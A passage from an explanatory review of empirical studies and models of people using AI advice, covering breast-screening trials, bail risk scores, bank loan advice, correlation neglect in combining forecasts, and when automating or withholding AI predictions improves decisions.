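| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting more than doubled the estimated gain in cancers found, to 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It also changed the estimated effect on recalls from a large increase to a slight decrease that may be due to chance. Presumably, the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women.

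Weighting can only correct for differences that researchers have measured. Eisemann and colleagues checked for unmeasured differences by repeating the analysis with a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect. They found a difference in detection of 0.8%, which is reassuring. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible.

More than half of the extra cases found with AI were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Radiologists found 1.4 of these cases per 1,000 women when they used AI and 0.8 when they did not. For invasive cancers the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PRAIM is therefore good evidence that this kind of support helps radiologists find more cases, but weaker evidence that it makes women healthier.

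The ScreenTrustCAD study, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, tested AI purely as a replacement for a radiologist, which neither of the other two studies did. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women.

### Bail decisions with a risk score

American judges have used simple prediction tools for years. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal record to score the risk of a missed court date or a new crime. Local rules then convert the scores into a recommendation, which judges are free to ignore. The PSA is far cruder than a modern AI model.

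Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) explains that the court received a PSA report only for defendants with even case numbers. A commissioner (a judicial officer) then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. One commissioner heard most of the cases, so the results largely reflect one person's use of the advice. The prosecution and defence also saw the report, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

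Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 58% were released on a signature bond without the report and 45% with it. But the report had no detectable effect on new criminal activity, which followed in 27% of cases without it and 28% with it. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change detectably either.

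Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The PSA may not have been good at telling high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County. Bail itself may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after one kind of decision but not the other.

If that estimate is right, even excellent advice could not have achieved much. For example, if the report changes the decision in 6 of every 100 cases, and 5% of those defendants respond to the change, behavior changes in 0.3 of every 100 cases, which would be very hard to detect. Advice on which possible cancers to investigate has more potential, because a missed cancer can get worse.

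### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A judge's errors in bail decisions can't be counted directly. When a judge imposes bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done without it, so nobody can tell whether it was unnecessary. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Attendance at hearings doesn't reveal these errors either, because a judge who detained everyone would have a perfect attendance record, since detained defendants can't miss hearings.

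*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can still reveal whether advice reduces the number of errors. An error here means either releasing someone who then offends or imposing bail on someone who would not have offended if released. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Without score | With score |
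|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 180 | 165 |
| Released and did not offend | 570 | 575 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Wrong releases, shown in the first row, fall by 15. To count the other kind of error, unnecessary bail, let G be the number of defendants in each group who would not offend if released. G is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without the score, the judge released 570 of these defendants and imposed unnecessary bail on the other G − 570. With the score, the judge released 575 and imposed unnecessary bail on G − 575. Unnecessary bail therefore falls by 5, whatever G is, and total errors fall by 20.

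The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, judges told defendants their scores and this changed the defendants' behavior.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. Decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the commissioner saw it and 69.9% when the commissioner did not. The share of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

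It is harder to tell whether the PSA would have done better on its own, because no defendant's bail depended on it alone. When the PSA recommended release but the commissioner imposed bail, we can't know what would have happened if the commissioner had followed the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only a range of possible error rates, but it was narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner when the researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant.

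How much this counts against the PSA depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a wrong release. When the outcome was missed hearings, the data favoured the commissioner if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad. The comparison was inconclusive below that ratio, and the data did not favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

Values matter even more in a second trial, which the same research group ran in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of them, and the judges were usually harsher. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the PSA and 23.6% when they did. In Dane County, when the PSA and the commissioner disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually the harsher one.

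To judge whether more lenient decisions are better, Imai and colleagues ask what each defendant would do under either decision. Bail prevents a crime only if the defendant would offend after release but not after bail. Others would behave the same way regardless, and some may offend only because they had to post bail. The researchers set the harm of a crime after release at 1 and varied the harm of imposing bail from 0 to 1. The more harm they assigned to bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. Two courts that weigh that harm differently could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the advice improved decisions in the same trial.

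### When judges override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied cases in which judges override an algorithm. They used bail decisions in an American city between October 2016 and March 2020, when judges could see both a risk score and a recommendation. They had no experiment, so they needed another way around the selective labels problem. Studies of this kind rely on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges then release some defendants of the kind that strict judges would detain, which shows how such defendants behave when released.

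Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A rule against overrides would have improved most judges' decisions in this city but worsened those of the best judges. In Dane County the commissioner did better than the PSA, so the finding may not carry over to other courts.

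Overriding a risk score is not always a mistake, since a judge may care about things the score doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges systematically departed from the scores' recommendations in sentencing, which suggests that they had other aims. The scores influenced sentences, but the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that its effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have been modest at most.

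### Investment advice from a banker or an AI

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied people who receive advice from a professional who has used AI. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on personal loans. Then 27 bankers at a large German savings bank saw the model's risk ratings and made the final recommendations, 30% of which differed from the AI's.

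In October and November 2021, 130 customers at two bank branches each considered ten loans, with 100 euros to invest in each. They made a first decision, saw advice and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group got advice from the AI alone. The other two got advice from a banker who had the AI's advice, but only one of these groups was told about the AI.

After statistical adjustment, customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with AI than when it came from the AI alone. The two sources sometimes gave different advice, but even on the four loans where they agreed completely, customers still followed the banker 79% of the time and the AI 68%.

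The banker's advice was no more accurate, since both sources were right about seven of the ten loans. Customers followed the banker about as often when they didn't know AI was involved. In an online follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues found that the banker's influence came mainly from emotional trust, not from a belief that a banker and an AI make better predictions together.

Yang and colleagues estimate a 44.9% gain in payoffs from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one. Large losses count heavily on that scale, so the figure isn't the percentage increase in customers' average earnings in euros. The estimated effect on the log scale was 0.371. Raising a payoff from 0 to 100 euros adds ln(101), or about 4.6, so avoiding a total loss on 8 loans in every 100 would be enough to produce the whole effect (0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37). The average payoff would then rise by only about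 8 euros per loan. The gain appeared only on riskier loans, which fits this explanation.

The stakes were also lower than in most real investing. The loans were old and their outcomes known, the bank's customers were not risking their own savings, and only lottery winners received the proceeds of a decision. Still, the experiment separates trust from accuracy unusually well. The banker's involvement led customers to rely more on advice that was fairly good, and this made them money. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the predictions were unreliable.

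### Comparing places and periods

Courts and hospitals often introduce a tool together with other changes. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) examined the effects of "PSA-related policy changes" in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, so they studied the whole reform rather than the assessment's score alone. A court that compares results before and after such a reform can't tell whether the advice or the new policy made the difference.

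None of these studies shows how results change as people consult AI in a larger share of decisions. The trials in Sweden, Wisconsin and Utah compare cases with the tool to cases without it. In PRAIM, radiologists used the AI viewer for about 40% of first and second readings, so the adoption rate, p, was about 0.4. The rate varied widely between radiologists, but they chose how often to use the viewer, so any difference in results between heavy and light users would mostly reflect differences in the radiologists and the scans they read.

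Two studies tracked changes in how much judges relied on the advice, not in how often they received it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. But an election puts other pressures on a judge, so this is weak evidence about the effect of relying more on an algorithm. In an earlier version of their sentencing paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

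The share of cases with advice could affect the results of even a well-run trial. In Dane County, the same commissioner decided most cases with and without the PSA report. Someone who reads the report in half of all cases may learn which facts raise the score and start weighing them in the other half. The advice would then affect both groups of defendants, and the trial would understate its effect.

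## When can a person and an AI together beat either alone?

In the experiments described so far, people with AI advice usually did better than people alone but often did worse than the AI alone. For the combination to beat both, the less accurate of the two must have information the other lacks, and the person must give each source roughly the right weight. A small error in the weights can eliminate the entire benefit.

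### How much the less accurate source can add

Suppose a person and an AI both forecast the same quantity, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let σh and σa be the standard deviations of the person's and the AI's errors, which measure the typical size of each. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 when one error gives no clue to the other and 1 when the two always rise and fall together. In the earlier shop manager example, the correlation was 0.

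If the final forecast puts a weight of w on the AI and 1 − w on the person, its average squared error is

(1 − w)²σh² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on the AI:

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

The best weight on the person has the same denominator, with σa² − ρσhσa on top. If the AI is more accurate, the denominator is positive, so the person deserves a positive weight only if σa² is larger than ρσhσa. Dividing both sides by σhσa turns this into

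ρ < σa / σh

The less accurate source should get positive weight in the combined forecast only if the correlation between the two sources' errors is below the smaller error divided by the larger. This limit applies whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Above it, the best weight on the less accurate source is negative, which means moving the forecast away from that source's answer. Few people would do this with their own opinion, even though it is mathematically sound.

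If the person's error is 10 and the AI's is 6, the limit is 0.6. Someone who knows both errors but ignores the correlation will use the precision weights from the shop example, which are 100/136 on the AI's forecast and 36/136 on their own.

| Correlation | Best weight on the AI | Error with best weights | Error if the person ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 5.64 | 5.68 |
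| 0.5 | 0.92 | 5.96 | 6.18 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.36 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best mix has an error of 5.96, only slightly below the AI's 6. A person who judges the accuracy of both sources perfectly but ignores the correlation gets 6.18, and would have done better to copy the AI. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because the mix beats the person alone but not the AI.

At this correlation, the combination beats the AI only if the person's own forecast gets a weight between 0 and 0.16. Liu and Sinchaisri's participants gave advice a weight of about 0.4, so their own view got about 0.6, which would produce an error of 7.5 here.

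The most accurate AI isn't necessarily the best adviser. If the AI in this example were replaced with one whose error is 7 but whose mistakes are unrelated to the person's, the best mix would have an error of 5.73, and the person could find that mix without considering correlation. Wolczynski and colleagues similarly argue for designing AI advisers around the weaknesses of the person they advise, even if that makes the AI somewhat less accurate on its own.

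### Counting the same evidence twice

Errors are correlated when two sources draw on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model this by letting the person and the AI each average a set of clues from a common pool. The example above fits their model if the person has 36 clues, the AI has 100, and 30 of these are shared. If each clue has a variance of 3,600, the errors have standard deviations of 10 and 6 and a correlation of 0.5.

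The person's forecast deserves so little weight because they have only six clues that the AI lacks. Ignoring the correlation amounts to averaging 136 clues when only 106 exist, because 30 are counted twice. If the AI had all 36 of the person's clues, the correlation would be exactly 0.6, the limit at which the person has nothing to add.

Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. According to Amin and colleagues, whether AI advice helps someone who makes this mistake depends on the overlap, which they define as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has (0.3 in the example). If the overlap is below half, even a weak AI improves the person's decisions. If it is above half, a weak AI makes them worse, because it mostly repeats the person's own evidence and the person takes the repetition for confirmation.

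In one of their cases, the overlap is 0.67 and the person's evidence is as precise as the prior belief. By their formulas, advice from an AI that is less than 68% as precise as the person makes the person's decisions worse. Between 68% and about 110%, the person with AI beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Above about 110%, the AI alone beats the person with AI. If the overlap is above 0.75, the person with AI never beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

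Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves, unless people get better at using AI. Their model leaves some room for doubt, because the AI can use only the clues it has access to. If the person has enough evidence of another kind, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, the AI may run out of clues before it passes the threshold. They leave it to future research to measure how much the person's evidence and the AI's overlap in real occupations.

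When two sources make independent errors, their agreement can be much stronger evidence than either source's record suggests. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both assess the patient and flag it, the chance is 83%. The second figure holds only if the false alarms are independent. If the same harmless shadow on a scan tends to set off both, the second flag adds little, and a doctor who treats it as confirmation will be much too confident.

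### Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professionals make this mistake. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each condition and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Along with the X-ray, the researchers showed them the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart.

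The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that uses only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy by how close each answer was to the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined CheXpert's probabilities with the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Seeing the AI's probabilities narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but it did not detectably improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they failed to combine it well with the AI's predictions.

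The average combines gains and losses. AI advice improved accuracy when CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when CheXpert gave a middling probability. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition less accurate. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not have lost accuracy in any of these groups.

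To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. In terms of odds (the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent), it is

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The strength of the AI's evidence is how much that evidence should multiply the odds. A radiologist who updates correctly has b and d both equal to 1 and adjusts the strength for what they already know. The best-fitting version of the model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and theirs.

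People who underweight advice can still be misled by it. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. On its own, the AI's estimate is evidence for the condition, since it raises the odds to 3.9 times the base-rate odds. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would end up at about 50% (0.67^0.88 × 3.9^0.26 gives odds of about 1). But the AI's estimate is lower than the radiologist's and comes from the same image, including the shadow, so it is probably a reason to go below 40%.

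The data show this pattern. When CheXpert's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised radiologists' estimates on average, although a correct combination would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' assessments by what the theory predicts for someone who ignores the overlap:

| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of assessments | Observed change in error |
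|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the radiologist the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about 0.2 points, which is why the advice could influence people's decisions so much and still leave their average accuracy almost unchanged.

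A modern image classifier would give better advice than CheXpert, which is old, but it would draw on the same image as the radiologist, so their information would still overlap.

### Why people rely too much and too little at once

Correlation neglect can produce both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the forecasting example, the person gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when the right weight was 0.92. If the accuracies were swapped, so that the person's error was 6 and the AI's was 10, the same reasoning would give the AI a weight of 0.26 when the right weight was 0.08. The combined error would be 6.18, worse than the person's error alone. Someone who always makes this mistake will rely too little on an AI that is more accurate than they are and too much on one that is less accurate. This can look like stubbornness or gullibility, even if the person has no bias for or against AI.

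Reliance also varies from case to case. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that whether people accept advice depends partly on their confidence in their own answer, which is often misplaced. People will then reject good advice when they are wrong but confident, and accept bad advice when they are right but hesitant. Martin (2026) found in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. In a separate 2024 analysis of the chest X-ray experiment, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would gain.

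People vary in how readily they accept AI advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all. Overall, radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too blunt a measure to show which explanation is right.

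### Explanations, stated confidence and forced reflection

A remedy that only makes people more sceptical, or more trusting, can reduce accuracy. The doctor in the earlier table of 100 cases got 70 right alone, gained 12 by following good advice and lost 4 by following bad advice. Suppose a warning makes this doctor a quarter less likely to follow any advice. Over-reliance falls from 4 cases to 3, but the gains from good advice fall from 12 to 9, so the number of correct decisions drops from 78 to 76. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success. To raise accuracy, a remedy generally has to help people tell good advice from bad.

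Explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance, and in some studies they may have increased it, according to Amin and colleagues' review of earlier research. An explanation can make wrong advice as persuasive as right advice. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations may help mainly when people also learn whether the AI was right. In the clue model, an explanation that showed exactly which clues the AI had used could also help, because the person could then add only the six new ones. This would reduce the error to 5.83, compared with 5.96 for the best mix of the two forecasts without that information. An explanation that only justified the AI's conclusion would not tell the person which clues to add.

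Showing people the AI's confidence helps more, but much of the problem remains. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which American adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and could search the web for evidence. In the main comparison, each participant judged some statements without AI and others with GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, meaning that 70% of the statements given a probability of 70%, for example, are true.

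Participants classified 68.9% of statements correctly without the AI, 72.3% when shown its exact probability, and 72.5% when shown one of three probability levels, much like a traffic light. Copying the AI every time would have given 73.3%. Participants rightly relied on their own research when the AI's confidence was low, but they overruled it too often when its confidence was high.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that giving people a realistic view of their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their view of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, weighed their own evidence about right but gave the AI's far too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust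 outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. That is a guess based on two experiments with different tasks and AI systems. If it is right, telling people to trust AI more would help radiologists but do little for amateur fact-checkers.

Ratings from other models may also help against over-reliance, as in the earlier trial that gave physicians a traffic light for each recommendation.

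Forced reflection means making people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Amin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that this can reduce over-reliance. In a more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, however, physicians who had to answer before seeing the AI's opinion scored no higher than those who saw it first. The "safety net" in German breast screening, by contrast, prompted a second look only when a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, and those second looks found cancers. Reflection is probably more useful when something specific prompts it than as a routine step before every decision.

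### Choosing which cases to automate

If people can't easily learn to weigh advice, an organisation can choose which cases to give them and what to tell them about the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to make these choices without modelling how people think. It is based on a single curve, V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see a calibrated AI probability of x.

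1. Show people the AI's probability for many cases and record how often they are right at each value of x. This gives V(x), with all their biases and habits included.
2. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of copying the AI, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If the AI puts a statement at 90%, copying it will be right 90% of the time.
3. Automate the cases in which copying the AI is more accurate, and give people the rest.
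4. Use the shape of V to decide what to tell people about the cases they get. Suppose half of these cases have a probability of 0.4 and half have 0.6. If people see the exact figures, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If they learn only that the average is 0.5, it is V(0.5). Where V is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, full disclosure is at least as good. Where it bulges upwards, a vaguer message can be better.

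If a person combines the evidence correctly, V(x) is at least as high as the accuracy of copying the AI, so automation would never improve accuracy. Automation is worthwhile only when people make mistakes or their time is expensive.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have achieved by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, copying it would have been more accurate. The curve relating participants' accuracy to the AI's probability was roughly convex, which favours full disclosure of that probability. The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of several arrangements, then tested those arrangements on new participants.

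| Arrangement | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see three levels of AI confidence | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

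The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, so people and AI achieved complementarity, almost entirely by dividing the work. Showing people the AI's probability in the cases left to them added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. But if people must make every decision, as the law or public opinion may require, advice is well worth having, since it raised their accuracy by more than 3 points.

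The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on how the AI arrived at it. That assumption generally fails when the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between the two was low (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), and the predictions came within 1.6 points of the results. The predictions might be much less reliable in radiology, where the overlap is large.

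The radiology experiment nevertheless supports the same conclusion. It compared radiologists alone, AI alone and radiologists with AI, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. Even with a very high cost for a missed diagnosis, the best policy gave only about half of the cases to radiologists, most of them without the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they would use the AI's prediction in far more cases.

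In an August 2026 revision of the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. By itself, it classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. People who saw its probabilities and made every decision would get about 83% right. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These estimates assume that people respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o in 2024. If they do, people can add little to the model's accuracy on this task.

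### Advice for people who follow only some of it

An organisation can also change the advice itself to allow for the fact that people won't always take it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show why this matters when one decision leads to another. Imagine a doctor who has a usual treatment worth 0.5 on some scale of benefit. An AI recommends a new treatment, which is worth 0.55 if the doctor also follows the AI's advice on the next step. If the doctor starts the new treatment but then falls back on old habits, the result is −0.45. (The medical story is only an illustration, but the payoffs come from the paper's example.)

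Let θ be the probability that the doctor follows the AI at each step. The expected benefit is

(1 − θ) × 0.5 + θ² × 0.55 + θ(1 − θ) × (−0.45)

A doctor who never follows the AI's advice gets a benefit of 0.5, and one who always follows it gets 0.55. One who follows it half the time gets only 0.275. The benefit falls as the doctor follows more of the advice, until the share followed (θ) is a little under one half. It then rises, but passes 0.5 again only when θ reaches 0.95. The doctor receives advice at every step and its quality never changes, so this U-shaped curve doesn't show the effects of wider adoption or more accurate AI.

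In this example, the AI should recommend the usual treatment unless the doctor is at least 95% likely to follow each piece of advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove more generally that if a system adjusts its recommendations to how often people follow them, greater compliance never makes the expected result worse, and that result is never worse than it would be without advice. In a simulation of machine maintenance, a system that wrongly assumed full compliance lost up to 13% of the achievable return. When one decision doesn't affect the next, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, the best recommendation is the same however often people follow it.

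Some evidence from practice suggests that such adjustments help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2022 study of Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and colleagues. Workers there often ignored the box sizes that an algorithm recommended. Changing the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to overrule the algorithm cut non-compliance by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

The basic model treats compliance as random. If people mostly reject advice when they know better, partial compliance is less of a problem and may even be desirable. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) allows for this by assuming that people are more likely to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise have made a mistake. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate how likely a particular expert is to accept each piece of advice. Their system gives advice only when the expected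 improvement justifies the time the expert would spend on a disagreement. Both approaches require data on what people decide without advice, which an organisation can no longer collect once everyone sees the AI's answer first.

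## Can advice make decisions worse even for a rational person?

Accurate advice can lower the quality of even a rational person's decisions if it leads them to check less themselves. The person may still be better off overall, because checking takes time and effort. The people in the models below know how reliable the AI is and update their beliefs correctly. Unlike the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, they don't count the same evidence twice.

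*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a decision in three steps. A person receives AI advice, chooses how much costly checking to do, and then acts. For example, a doctor might see a risk score, decide whether to order tests, and then choose a treatment. The advice is free and arrives every time, so adoption is 1.

### Quality and the cost of checking

Gross utility is the average payoff from the final action, which is a measure of decision quality. Net utility also takes account of the effort:

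net utility = gross utility − cost of checking

The person decides how much to check by maximising net utility, but Chen and colleagues judge the advice by gross utility, which leaves out the effort of checking. They do this because effort is hard to observe, and organisations often evaluate decisions separately from it.

The cost of checking rises with the amount of uncertainty it removes. The main examples measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, −Σ μ(x) ln μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability of possibility x. Entropy is zero when the person is certain and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. The cost is the entropy before checking minus the average entropy afterwards. The person can choose any amount of checking, from a quick look that makes one diagnosis slightly more likely to a full set of tests that establishes the diagnosis.

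### An alert that ends the testing

In one of the paper's examples, 30% of patients would benefit mildly from a treatment (a payoff of 1), 60% have a condition that makes it harmful (−3), and 10% are severely ill and would benefit greatly (3). Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. Treating everyone would give an average payoff of −1.2, so a doctor who couldn't test patients would treat nobody.

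The testing needed for complete certainty would subtract 0.898 from the doctor's utility, but the average payoff would rise only to 0.6. The doctor therefore tests only partially, which gives a gross utility of 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the testing leaves a net utility of 0.120.

Now suppose an AI flags every severely ill patient and no one else, and gives no further information. The doctor treats the flagged patients without testing them. Treating the rest would harm two patients for every one it helped, and the doctor neither tests nor treats them.

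| Patients | Share | Treated without AI | Treated with AI | Payoff without AI | Payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild benefit | 30% | 44.5% | 0% | 0.133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | 1.4% | 0% | −0.026 | 0 |
| Severely ill | 10% | 85.6% | 100% | 0.257 | 0.300 |
| Gross utility | | | | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of checking | | | | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net utility | | | | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The AI improves care for the severely ill and prevents the few harmful treatments. But patients who would have benefited mildly from treatment now get none, and this loss outweighs the gains, so gross utility falls by 17.6%. Net utility still more than doubles because the doctor has stopped testing.

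It's rational to stop because the severe cases were the main reason to test. With these costs, a doctor who would otherwise treat nobody finds testing worthwhile only if the average of e^(payoff from treatment) across the possible patients is above 1. Before the advice, that average is

0.3 × e¹ + 0.6 × e⁻³ + 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.85

Severely ill patients contribute 2.01 of this. Once the AI has identified them, the average among the remaining patients is only 0.94. The search for severe cases also found many of the mild ones, but it stops when the AI finds the severe cases by itself.

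Cheaper tests would reduce the loss but might not eliminate it. If testing cost half as much, the doctor would keep testing unflagged patients, but by the same formulas, gross utility would still be slightly lower with the AI (0.505) than without it (0.533).

### When no advice can do harm

To find out when such losses are possible, Chen and colleagues use a function they call the continuation gross value, G(μ). Here μ is a person's belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility, and G(μ) is the quality of the decision the person makes after starting from μ and doing as much checking as they find worthwhile.

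Advice replaces the prior belief μ₀ with one of several new beliefs. Message y arrives with probability α_y and leads to belief μ_y. For a rational person, the average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior, so Σ α_y μ_y = μ₀. In the treatment example, the flag appears with probability 0.1 and leads to the belief (0, 0, 1). Its absence has probability 0.9 and leads to (1/3, 2/3, 0). The weighted average of these two beliefs is the prior, (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

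Average quality with the advice is Σ α_y G(μ_y), and quality without it is G(μ₀). The advice is harmless if

Σ α_y G(μ_y) ≥ G(Σ α_y μ_y)

This inequality holds for every prior and every possible set of messages exactly when G is convex. A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex function never passes below the graph. If G is not convex, some line between two points on its graph is below the graph at some belief between them. An AI with two messages that lead to the beliefs at the ends of that line will lower quality for someone whose prior is the belief in between. In the treatment example, the line is at 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.300, while the graph is at 0.364.

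If the person had no way to check, G would always be convex, because the expected payoff of each action is a straight-line function of the belief, and the highest of several straight lines can bend only upwards. Free advice would then never lower the quality of a rational person's decisions. Advice can do harm because people who can check choose the amount of checking that is best for net utility, which may not be best for G.

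Advice never lowers net utility when entropy determines the effort of checking. With some other measures of effort, advice can lower both gross and net utility, and Chen and colleagues give an example. This can happen even though the person could still run the same tests as before, because under those measures the same tests can take more effort on average when the person starts from the beliefs the advice produced.

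### Two possibilities and two kinds of checking

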